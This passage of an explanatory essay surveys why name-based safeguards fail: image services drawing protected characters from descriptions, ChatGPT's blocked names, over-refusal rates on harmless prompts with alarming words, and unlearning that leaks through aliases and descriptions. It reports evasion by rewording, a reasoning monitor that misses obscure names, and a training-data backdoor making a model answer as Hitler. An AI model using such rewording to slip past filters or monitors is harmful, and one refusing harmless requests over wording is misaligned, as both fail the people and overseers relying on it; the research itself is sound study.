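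Those rates would produce many false alarms in everyday use. Suppose 100 requests in 10,000 describe a protected character. The detector would catch about 94 of them and flag about 329 of the other 9,900, so 22% of its alarms would be correct. This matters less for a negative prompt than for a refusal, since steering an ordinary picture of a kitchen away from Mario will usually do little harm. The detector also has to supply the right name, which is a harder problem, but the question in this test could be answered with a yes or a no.

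A word list relies on the user to supply the name. Here, another component recognises the target from a description, and the name then specifies exactly what the image model should avoid.

Sarna and colleagues at the reinsurer Munich Re repeated part of the experiment with human judges and the same 50 characters. Their rewriting replaces the name with ten descriptive keywords, so it also compares named requests with described ones. The table shows the share of characters that the judges thought infringed copyright.

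| Request | Negative prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Ten keywords | None | 12% | 38% | 32% |
| Name | Name | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Ten keywords | Name | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Removing the name made more difference here than it had for He and colleagues, perhaps because ten keywords give a model less information than 60 words. Negative prompts also reduced some pictures to an empty background, which avoids infringement but gives the user nothing useful.

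*Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (Chiba-Okabe and Su, 2024) adds a step that depends less on names. The system generates several pictures from differently worded requests and returns the one with the smallest average distance from the others. Most moustached characters don't look like Mario, so the most typical picture is unlikely to be him. Compared with rewriting and negative prompts alone, the method more than halved the number of protected characters when users gave names, and almost eliminated them when users didn't. It fails when the model's typical output is itself the protected character, as seems to happen with the phrase "Italian plumber". If most of the pictures show Mario, choosing the most typical one makes him more likely to appear.

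### Image services in 2026

Commercial services have changed since the first of these studies, but in March 2026 most still produced characters from descriptions. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. On average, about 50% of the prompts that named the subject produced a recognisable picture of it or of another protected subject, compared with 27–28% of the prompts that used only a description or keywords. The services refused just 7–8% of the prompts without names.

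The averages combine very different policies. The three models that anyone can download and run refused nothing. Of the 11 commercial models, only three refused often: Amazon's Titan Image G2 and Nova Canvas, and Runway's Gen-4 Image. They refused about 80% of the prompts with names, and nearly all of those that didn't involve logos. These three models produced recognisable pictures about as often for named subjects as for described ones. Blocking names removed the advantage of using a name but did little about descriptions.

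The same three services refused only 1–2% of the prompts about logos. OpenAI's DALL·E 3, by contrast, refused logos more often than any other category, at 24%. Lists of banned names may partly explain such gaps, since each list covers only the kinds of name someone chose to include. Hoag and colleagues couldn't tell, because the services return the same error whichever component refuses. But some component must react to more than names, because Titan Image G2 refused more often when descriptions gave more detail, rejecting 29% of the 30-word ones and 42% of the 60-word ones.

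These rates are approximate. The model that judged the pictures was right on only 68% of a separate set of 14,809 labelled images, and it tended to report protected subjects that weren't there. A small language model wrote the descriptions and got some details wrong, such as giving Wonder Woman golden hair. Better descriptions might well have produced more recognisable pictures.

Yin and colleagues show examples from ChatGPT and Gemini in which generic wording produced protected characters, although both services restrict requests that name them. *InGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba on a safeguard for image models, tests whether the system catches requests for five characters by name. However, it treats a request for "a round blue robot animal without ears" as harmless, although the description is meant to resemble the cartoon robot Doraemon. This policy is defensible because people may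 draw blue robots, but a high score on the test wouldn't mean that the safeguard stops users who describe Doraemon.

### The names ChatGPT would not output

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to 404 Media, typing any of these names in a conversation also caused the error. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the consumer versions of ChatGPT, not OpenAI's API. OpenAI had therefore added the filter to one product, and the models behind it could still produce the names.

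Some of the six had complained about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT claimed that he had gone to prison in a bribery case in which he was the whistleblower. TechSpot reports that OpenAI agreed to filter out the falsehood. Turley, a law professor in Washington, had written that ChatGPT defamed him. Zittrain is a law professor at Harvard who studies internet governance, and Scorza was then a member of Italy's data-protection authority.

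The filter on the name "Brian Hood" was meant to stop a false claim about one man. It also stops true statements about him and every statement about anyone else with that name, which ZME Science calls very common. But it wouldn't stop the model from telling the same story about "the mayor of Hepburn Shire", the district that Hood led.

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which David Mayer the filter was about. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* mentions David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, and reports speculation that somebody had used European data-protection law to have the name removed. Other reports pointed to a theatre historian who had died in 2023. He had already had trouble with security lists, which also matched names rather than people, because a wanted militant had once used his name as an alias. Several people share the name David Faber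 too.

OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake and it was working on a fix. Less than a day later, ZME Science found that ChatGPT could output the name again. The other five names remained blocked. OpenAI doesn't seem to have publicly explained those blocks or said whether or when it lifted them.

### Alarming words in harmless requests

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can make a similar mistake without any word list. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, but the word "kill" alone may trigger a refusal. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues published *XSTest*, which contains 250 harmless prompts like this one and a set of unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright.

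Models have since improved greatly on that test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran it in August 2026 on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts. The same models refused more of the harmless requests in newer, harder sets: 6–33% of the 1,319 prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and 15–45% of the 1,187 in FalseReject. The prompts in these two sets were chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users meet a refusal. But the gap suggests that developers have fixed the familiar examples more thoroughly than the underlying tendency to refuse harmless requests because of their wording.

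Those figures cover only refusals that the models wrote. Some services also have a separate classifier that can stop a request before the model answers. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the prompts itself, and the classifier stopped another 17.4%. Counting only the model's own refusals would therefore miss almost three-quarters of the blocked requests.

Wording can also mislead researchers, who commonly count refusals by searching replies for typical opening phrases. Jordan compared this method with the verdicts of two judge models across all the test sets. The phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because that model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational style, the search gave 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges.

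Refusals are far more frequent in some specialised fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent identical biology research prompts to a range of models and found overall refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but 51.9% of the borderline ones, which is hard to explain if it was judging risk. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of single words, and some developers may have decided to restrict the whole subject.

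*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of the words. The model refused 59% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words and 8% of harmless prompts that didn't. A probe that checked the model's internal state for signs of harm gave the prompts with alarming words a low score of 0.23. The internal state apparently contained information that these prompts were mostly harmless, but the model still refused many of them. The two groups of prompts came from different collections, so the alarming words may not account for the whole gap.

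*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) uses matched pairs of harmful and neutral words to find a direction in the model's internal representations, then scores each remaining word in the vocabulary along that direction. Some words make the model more likely to refuse and others make it less likely to, even when the request stays the same.

The refusals that developers use for training may be part of the cause. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates each one into a statement that the model won't help and an explanation of why. It finds that formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when they contain no explicit refusal. This is plausibly because a stock opening fits any harmful request, while an explanation has to fit the particular one, so the model can learn to produce the opening from a few alarming words.

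### Whether the missing name makes the difference

When a service refuses to draw Wonder Woman by name but draws her from a description, the two requests differ in more than the name. The description is longer, contains more visual detail and may not mention her publisher. A researcher has to keep these constant to show that the name caused the refusal.

In the study by Hoag and colleagues, one group of prompts gave a character's name followed by a description of up to 60 words. The three strictest services still refused about 80% of these prompts. They refused prompts containing only the description between a fifth and a half as often, so the extra length and detail hadn't caused the drop. Removing the name is the most likely cause, although the prompts with names also included a label such as "DC Comics", which was removed too. A study by He and colleagues also found that adding unrelated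 words such as "dancing" to a character's name generally made no difference to how many characters the model drew.

The evidence on language models is more mixed. There are many ways to write a jailbreak, a request designed to get round a model's safeguards, and most change much more than a name. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examines AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, and finds that they contain unusually many openly alarming expressions. It argues that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely incriminate themselves so plainly. If so, a model could do well on these sets partly by reacting to vocabulary, then do worse against real attackers.

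*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* gives evidence that a learned refusal needn't depend on particular words. It compared AdvBench requests that contain alarming words with those that don't. The model refused 100% of both groups, and the probe for harm gave both about the same score, 0.98. But nobody had written the second group to hide its purpose, so the result doesn't show how well learned refusals work against someone who chooses words to avoid them.

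Rewording can also change what a user is asking for. Jordan took 265 cases in which one of the six models had sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or a script, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The model then complied every time in 263 of them. Since the topic hadn't changed, the refusals can't have depended on it alone. The developer may have wanted to allow explanations, so these 263 answers shouldn't be counted as safeguard failures. A comparison between a named target and a described one is fair only if both requests would give the user the same thing.

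### New names for banned subjects

People who post on social media have dealt with word filters for much longer than people who use image models, and they have responded with substitute words. On TikTok and similar platforms, "unalive" came to mean "kill" or "dead", and "accountant" became a name for a sex worker. Journalists call this vocabulary algospeak. Many of its users want to talk about grief, health or their work without losing their audience, and have no wish to break a rule. The platforms don't publish complete lists of the words that cause trouble. *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), an interview study of TikTok creators by Ella Steen and colleagues, found that creators often had to guess which words those were.

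In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues found the same process in a larger dataset of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. After Instagram restricted certain tags, members of these communities adopted altered spellings, which became more elaborate over time. Participation was higher around the new spellings than around the original tags. The study can't show that the restrictions caused the higher participation, but they clearly didn't end the conversations.

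A coined word starts a new chain of reference, as "Gus" did for Mario, and an outsider who meets "accountant" in this sense has to learn the convention. A fixed list misses such a word at first, and moderators can't always solve the problem by adding it. Banning "unalive" blocks little other speech because the word has few other uses, but banning "accountant" would also block accountants who mention their job.

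Language models have an advantage here. A model trained on enough posts that use "unalive" will usually understand the word, and it can use the surrounding sentence to tell whether "accountant" means the profession or is code for a sex worker. It will have more trouble with a word coined after its training ended, unless the context makes the meaning clear. A private code between two friends may never reach a moderator, but a word that helps strangers find each other has to become widely known, and then the people who maintain the filter can learn it too.

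## Removing a named subject from a trained model

Filters and refusals leave a model's knowledge intact, so some developers try to remove chosen knowledge from the trained model instead. This is called unlearning, or concept erasure in work on image models. If it worked completely, the model couldn't draw Mario from any prompt, so nobody would have to recognise requests for him. But the developer still has to specify what to remove, and usually does so with examples that contain the name.

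### Three training objectives

Unlearning usually means training the model a little further. The developer collects a forget set of examples the model should lose, such as questions and answers about Mario, and a retain set of examples it should keep, such as questions and answers about other characters. Training then adjusts the model to minimize an objective, which is a formula that scores the model on these examples.

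Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs ordinary training backwards. Let p_θ(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Ordinary training raises this probability for the right answers, and gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

L_GA = E[log p_θ(y | x)]

where E is the average over the forget set. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the objective keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Past a certain point, the model can lose the ability to write sentences.

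Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less hard as the answer becomes less likely. Its objective is

L_NPO = −(2/β) E[log σ(β log(p_ref(y | x) / p_θ(y | x)))]

where p_ref is the original model's probability, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how soon the pressure fades. At the start, NPO lowers the answer's probability as forcefully as gradient ascent does. With β = 0.1, the force drops to about two-thirds once the answer is 1,000 times less likely than it was, and to about 2% once it is 10²⁰ times less likely. An answer of 20 tokens reaches that second point when each token has become ten times less likely.

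Developers often add a term to either objective to penalise the new model for predicting differently from the original on the retain set.

For image models, a common method is Erasing Stable Diffusion (ESD), which builds the arithmetic of a negative prompt into the model itself. It keeps a frozen copy of the original. Let ε\*(x, c, t) be the noise that the frozen copy predicts in an unfinished picture x at step t, given the prompt c, and let ε\*(x, t) be its prediction with no prompt. The target for training is

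a = ε\*(x, t) − η [ε\*(x, c, t) − ε\*(x, t)]

and the objective is the squared distance between the new model's prediction and that target:

L_ESD = ‖ε_θ(x, c, t) − a‖²

If c is "Mario", the part in square brackets is the difference his name makes to the picture. The target reverses this difference, with a strength set by η, so the trained model moves the picture away from Mario whenever the prompt contains his name.

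In all three formulas, the name enters through the prompt, as part of x in the first two and as c in the third. Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, built a typical forget set. They gave a language model an encyclopedia article about a person and told it to write questions and answers "explicitly naming the person", which produced 300 pairs. An objective computed on those pairs includes only questions that contain the name, so it has no term for the same question asked about "the founder of" some company.

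Training on questions that name the subject may still affect questions that only describe it. If a name and a description lead the model to the same internal state before it retrieves a fact, changing the retrieval will block both. If training only breaks the connection between the name and that state, a description can still reach it. The formulas don't determine which of these happens, so researchers have to test.

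### Asking an image model for what it has lost

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 company logos and seven kinds of unsafe picture. After erasing a concept, they prompted the model for it by name, by alias, and with short and long descriptions that ChatGPT had written without using the name. One description of a dog mentioned a loyal companion with a wagging tail. They generated 30 pictures from each prompt, and a classifier checked each picture for the concept.

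The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the classifier still found the erased object. It covers the four methods that Wei and colleagues applied to the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Name | Alias | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 83.5 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
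| Unified Concept Editing | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |

MACE worked best when the prompt named the object, but it left the object in almost 30% of the pictures made from long descriptions. Unified Concept Editing was much worse on names but slightly better on descriptions, so a developer who tested only with names would have chosen the worse method for users who describe the object. Two of the five methods, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not, hardly worked on objects at all.

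Wei and colleagues include "kitten" among the aliases for "cat", but a kitten is only one kind of cat. They didn't test aliases for celebrities or art styles because, they say, proper nouns lack synonyms, but many celebrities have well-known nicknames.

The other rows of the table need to be compared with the first. With MACE, the celebrity was absent from 97.6% of pictures made from long descriptions, but the figure was already 92.5% for the original model, which could rarely identify the person described. Similarly, long descriptions produced the right logo in 15.8% of pictures before erasure, and MACE reduced this only to 10.5%, whereas for named logos it cut the figure from 42.7% to 10.2%. A score for successful erasure can therefore be high because the original model never understood the description. The same erasure method could score much worse on a newer model that understands descriptions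 better.

Erasing a concept also makes the model worse at drawing similar ones. Before erasure, the model drew both similar and unrelated objects correctly in about 94% of pictures. After MACE removed an object, accuracy fell to 91.6% for unrelated objects and 79.4% for similar ones. Removing bicycles, for example, made the model worse at drawing motorbikes.

### Training on a list of phrases

One response is to put descriptions into the objective alongside the name. Xue and colleagues do this in CRCE, their extension of ESD. For each of 50 concepts, they asked a language model for 15 phrases that should disappear with the concept and 15 similar things that should stay. The language model also rated how certain it was about each phrase, which gave the phrase a weight between 0.2 and 1. The objective is

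L = L_ESD + (1/M) Σ C(c′) ‖ε_θ(c′) − a(c)‖² + (1/N) Σ C(r) ‖ε_θ(r) − ε\*(r)‖²

where C is the weight, c′ runs over M phrases to remove and r over N things to keep. The middle term makes the model respond to "Disney's iconic mascot" as ESD makes it respond to "Mickey Mouse". The last term holds its response to "Bugs Bunny" where it was.

Xue and colleagues trained on 10 of the 15 phrases and tested on the other five. In the table, the figures for unseen phrases are the percentage of pictures that still showed the erased concept, so lower is better. The figures for unseen neighbours are the percentage that correctly showed something the model was meant to keep.

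| Test | Model | Objects | Fictional characters | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen phrases | Before erasure | 91.6 | 30.1 | 17.9 |
| Unseen phrases | ESD | 39.9 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| Unseen phrases | CRCE | 26.3 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Unseen neighbours | Before erasure | 80.6 | 86.8 | 93.2 |
| Unseen neighbours | ESD | 69.9 | 71.2 | 68.4 |
| Unseen neighbours | CRCE | 79.6 | 80.3 | 87.0 |

The list clearly helped with celebrities, but the unseen phrases had produced the right person less than a fifth of the time even before erasure. For fictional characters, the ten extra phrases made almost no difference to the five unseen ones, but they did improve what the model kept.

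The object results are weaker evidence about descriptions than they seem. The CRCE list for "horse" is mostly kinds of horse, just as "Siamese cat" is a kind of "cat". Four of the five unseen phrases for "horse" are "domestic horse", "Arabian horse", "light riding horse" and "wild horse", which all contain the name, so a model that had only learned to avoid the word "horse" would do well on them.

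The lists also contain phrases that don't identify anyone. The one for Tom Cruise includes "Scientology adherent" and "international film sensation", which are true of many people. Low weights limit the damage but don't prevent it. When Xue and colleagues erased the Joker, his list included "Gotham City antagonist", and the model also stopped drawing Batman properly because it had learned to connect Batman so strongly with Gotham City.

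Longer lists can make removal less effective. The best setting used five phrases to remove and three things to keep at each training step. Using ten phrases to remove instead of five increased the share of unseen phrases that still produced the object from 26% to 34%.

### Changing the form of the question

Language models can reveal a fact in ways that image models can't, such as by choosing the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested this with a benchmark called ORT. They made two models unlearn 200 well-known people, then asked about those people in four forms: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a plain question that the model had to answer one letter at a time. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama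 3.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Training to refuse | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |

Training the model to refuse, by answering "I don't know" to questions about the person, works best on the kind of question used in training and barely affects multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO train on ordinary text about the person, so they work about as well on fill-in-the-blank prompts as on questions. They work less well when the answer consists of tokens that training didn't target, such as the letter B or the separate letters of a word.

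Multiple choice exaggerates the gap a little, because a model that had forgotten everything would still give the right answer out of four a probability of about 25%. Llama 3 started at 71%, so the largest relative fall to expect is about 65%, still far more than 6%.

The same table also covers people the models were supposed to remember. Training the models to refuse reduced the probability of correct answers to plain questions about these people by 48%, almost as much as the 58% reduction for the people they were supposed to forget. Most of this training's apparent success on plain questions therefore came from a general habit of refusing.

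ORT shows that the forgetting was tied to particular strings in both the question and the answer. The person's name stays in the question in all four forms, so ORT doesn't test what happens when a user leaves it out. Ye and colleagues also tried redirecting the model's internal representation of the person to someone else's. For Llama 3, this lowered the probability more than the other methods did in every form, but the drop ranged from 71% on plain questions to about 25% on multiple choice.

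### ShadowBench and questions without names

Maharjan and Liu designed ShadowBench to test what a model knows about a person the question doesn't name. Each question gives one fact about "the subject" and asks which of four other facts is true of the same person. For example, the given fact may be that the subject founded the space company Blue Origin, and the correct answer may be that the subject founded Amazon. The model has to identify the subject as Jeff Bezos and then recall that he founded Amazon.

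Early versions of the test contained clues that let models skip the middle step. A "she" in the question ruled out the men among the options, and a date in the 1950s ruled out people born later. Maharjan and Liu removed the pronouns and chose wrong options about people of the same sex and field, within 25 years of the subject. For comparison, they asked the same questions with the name put back. The subjects were either among the best-known 10% of people in their field or among the least-known 10% who had a long enough Wikipedia article.

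| Subjects | GPT-5.4, named | GPT-5.4, unnamed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, named | Claude Sonnet 4.6, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, well known | 97.6% | 92.5% | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Technology, obscure | 89.1% | 76.6% | 91.6% | 80.7% |
| Tennis, well known | 93.4% | 87.3% | 93.4% | 88.1% |
| Tennis, obscure | 85.1% | 78.0% | 84.8% | 79.1% |
| Actors, well known | 96.8% | 95.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
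| Actors, obscure | 77.6% | 56.9% | 78.4% | 61.7% |

Maharjan and Liu conclude that a model's knowledge is "lexically anchored", meaning that the name is the main trigger for retrieving it. That fits the results for obscure actors, where GPT-5.4 lost 21 percentage points, but not for famous ones, where both models lost less than two. The unnamed questions also require the model to know two facts about the person instead of one, so some of the loss would occur even if names had no special role.

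The small losses are the worrying ones for a prohibition, because they mean that a strong model can usually use a description of a famous person to retrieve everything else it has learned about them.

### An unlearned model that still writes the name

Maharjan and Liu then made Qwen3-8B unlearn Elon Musk. Qwen3-8B is an open model from Alibaba that reasons in writing before it answers. They used gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a retain term (called gradient difference), and NPO with a retain term. They tested the resulting models on questions that don't name Musk but that the original model had answered correctly while naming him in its reasoning, so the original scores 100% by construction.

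The table also gives ROUGE scores, which measure how much the wording of a model's answer overlaps with the correct answer. These scores are for direct questions, which contain the name.

| Measure | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, direct questions about Musk | 0.311 | 0.272 | 0.282 | 0.112 |
| ROUGE, direct questions on retained subjects | 0.272 | 0.312 | 0.294 | 0.102 |
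| Correct on unnamed questions about Musk | 100% | 58.4% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Correct on unnamed questions about similar people | 100% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Musk named in the reasoning | 100% | 93.5% | 89.6% | 92.2% |

After unlearning, the model still correctly answered between 58% and 69% of the questions that described Musk without naming him, where guessing would give 25%. In about nine cases out of ten, it wrote his name while working out the answer. It could identify him from a description and then use the information that unlearning was meant to remove.

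The ROUGE scores only partly support Maharjan and Liu's description of this as an "illusion of forgetting". The phrase implies that the model appears to have forgotten when asked directly, but direct recall fell clearly only for NPO. For the other two methods, it fell by about a tenth. Even NPO's drop was not specific to Musk, since ROUGE on retained subjects fell by nearly the same proportion.

Perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability, is better evidence of real suppression. Under NPO it rose from 2.5 to about 2,500 for Musk and from 3.2 to 466 for retained subjects. Correct answers about Musk became far less likely, and the effect on the other subjects was smaller.

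Gradient difference hardly singled Musk out on this test. It lowered the model's score by 31 points on questions that described him without naming him, and by 26 points on questions about similar people the model was meant to remember.

Gradient ascent stopped Llama 3 from naming Musk in its reasoning. But the model then answered only 48% of the questions about similar people, and Maharjan and Liu attribute the forgetting to general damage.

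To find out whether Qwen3-8B was using the subject's name or just mentioning it, the researchers repeated 50 questions it had answered correctly and told it not to mention the name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. They take this as causal evidence that writing the name helps the model find the second fact. It probably does, but the drop overstates the effect, because the model would probably have got a few of these questions wrong on a second attempt even without the new instruction. Accuracy also stayed well above chance, so the model could often do without the name.

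Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO experiment with other people as targets. For the well-known ones, the model named the target in at least 74% of its reasoning. For the obscure ones it never did, yet it still answered 60–90% of the questions. A monitor that searched a model's reasoning for forbidden names would therefore catch only the famous cases. The scores for the obscure people are rough, though, because the benchmark averages only about eight to eleven questions for each of them.

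### Aliases and logical equivalents

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test unlearning by using the principle of substitution, which they call Leibniz's law, to reach a forgotten fact through an alias of its subject. They also built five other kinds of indirect question from patterns in logic. In one, the model must eliminate every alternative but the forgotten answer, and in another it must reason backwards from a false consequence.

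Forgetting here means the share of the original accuracy that was lost. Across six methods and three models, forgetting looked worse with an alias than with a direct question in 11 of 18 comparisons. With Llama 3.1, the NPO method removed 72% of the accuracy on direct questions and 60% on aliases, while the RMU method removed 22% on direct questions and 82% on aliases.

Elimination questions were often harder to block. On the same model, NPO removed only 31% of the accuracy on them. Questions that need longer chains of reasoning can also make a method look more effective than it is, because a model whose reasoning has suffered will fail them whether or not it remembers the fact. Still, Qian and colleagues found no kind of question that was always the hardest to suppress, so adding aliases to the usual test isn't enough to make it complete.

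Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, compared several unlearning methods on prompts that gave only an alias, only a description, or a sentence with the name blanked out. Before unlearning, descriptions alone recovered information about the person 70% of the time. After a method called ReGLU, the model wrote the person's name in fewer than 2% of its answers on the main test, and recovery from direct questions fell from 77% to 55%, but recovery from descriptions rose to 82%. Recovery from descriptions was even higher after a simplified version of NPO, at 86%, but that method hadn't suppressed recovery from direct questions either, so its failure had little to do with names.

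Mahmood and colleagues propose weakening an internal pattern associated with the person. Their method reduced recovery from descriptions to 21% and from direct questions to 13%, but it also suppressed some musicians whom nobody had asked the model to forget.

### When better examples close the gap

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* offers the best evidence that unlearning need not be limited to a subject's name. In it, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed a small Llama model's knowledge of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after launch. They tested 25 facts with three kinds of question. One direct question is how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart, and its reverse is which shuttle broke apart that many seconds after liftoff. An indirect question refers to "the disaster of January 1986" instead of using the name. They counted a fact as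 known if the model gave the right answer to any of the many wordings used to test it.

The model was first trained on direct questions only. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal response to the data to be forgotten, seemed to work, as the model still knew only 4% of the facts when tested with direct questions. That rose to 80% when the test also included indirect questions, and to 100% with reverse questions. With NPO, the figure rose from 16% to 28% with indirect questions and to 92% with reverse ones. But after JensUn, the model knew none of the facts on direct or indirect questions, even though its training had included no indirect ones, so forgetting under a name can carry over to descriptions, at least with some methods.

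The narrow training also made the models react to the word itself. Most of the unlearned models could no longer identify the first repeated letter in "Challenger", a spelling question unrelated to the disaster. RMU disrupted answers involving "Challenger" but not lowercase "challenger". It acted somewhat like a word filter, which also blocks harmless uses of a word and misses variants of it.

Peleg and colleagues then added reverse questions to the forget set and a much wider range of material to the retain set, including the shuttle's earlier flights, other accidents, and unrelated uses of the word "Challenger". They still kept indirect questions out of training. NPO now left 12% of the facts known on direct and indirect questions combined, and none on reverse questions. RMU hardly improved. An improved version of JensUn left nothing known on any of the three types of question. When they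 used it to remove four topics one after another, 3% of the facts remained known under the worst wording, compared with 95% before.

This result weakens the general claim that unlearning only removes names. The wider retain set showed the model where the forbidden topic ended, which a list of names can't do, and the reverse questions stopped it from treating the name as the only way to reach the topic. But the targets were small sets of facts written out in advance, and the models had 3 to 9 billion parameters. Because the improved method works by training the model to refuse, it may leave some of the knowledge in place.

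### Putting removed knowledge back through the prompt

Even perfect removal wouldn't stop a user from describing the subject in the prompt. Suppose a developer has removed every trace of Mario from an image model, and a user asks for a stout man with a thick moustache, a red cap, blue overalls and white gloves. The model can still draw these features and combine them, so anyone familiar with Nintendo's games might recognise the result.

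Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out that large models learn from what is in the prompt, so a prompt can reintroduce a removed concept whenever the model keeps the simpler ideas needed to define it. They call this "ununlearning", in a paper of that name. Their argument applies even to exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains the model from scratch without the forbidden data. They conclude that developers who want to keep a capability out of use will still need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

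How much a description can restore depends on what was removed. If somebody's birthday was removed, a user can restore it only by typing the date, so she learns nothing from the answer. If chess was removed, she can paste in the rules, and the model may then play legal moves, though probably not strong ones. If the model can no longer draw a subject by name, a sentence describing a few of the subject's features is often enough, because the model can still draw those features.

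Removing the parts as well would prevent the model from drawing Mario, but a model that couldn't draw moustaches, caps or overalls would also be useless for drawing most plumbers. Such losses can spread quickly even when nobody intends them, as with the Joker and Batman.

### Inferring a subject that the text never names

A developer could instead delete every document that names the subject before training begins. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer censored knowledge from hints scattered across many documents. In one experiment, they trained a model further, using only distances between known cities and an unknown city labelled with a code number. Afterwards the model could say that the unknown city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. No training document had named Paris as the unknown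 city, and no single distance could identify it.

Betley and colleagues (2025) report a more troubling case in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's life and tastes, such as a love of Wagner. All of them fitted Adolf Hitler, but none named him or was true only of him. The model began to answer as though it were Hitler, even on subjects the facts didn't cover. A reviewer checking the facts one at a time for a forbidden name or an identifying description would have passed every one.

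In both experiments, the model had already learned about the subject under its ordinary name. It inferred a connection between that name and a description, such as that the city with the code number was Paris or that the person with these tastes was Hitler. Deleting names is a poor way to protect this sort of knowledge, which also includes the fact that Ana writes the anonymous blog. A model that had never read about Paris could have worked out roughly where the unknown city lay, but not that it has an Eiffel Tower.

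The experiments therefore show that removing a name from new training data offers little protection when the model already knows the subject. They don't show that a model can reconstruct a subject once all text about it is gone from the training data. Treutlein and colleagues also found that models were unreliable at inferring hidden facts, especially when the models were smaller or the facts more complicated.

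### Filtering the training data

Leaving the subject out of the training data has produced more durable results than removing it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents about a dangerous area of biology. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. Unrelated abilities didn't suffer noticeably.

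Researchers at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to remove harmful technical material from the training data, and the model's accuracy on a test of that material fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have given 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. The model had little of this knowledge even without the filter, which makes the result hard to apply to larger models.

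Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering training data worked better as models grew. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model did only about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

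Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help someone who asks a company to remove them from a model already in use. Retraining a large model for each request would cost far too much. Filtering doesn't prevent ununlearning either. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model could search the web.

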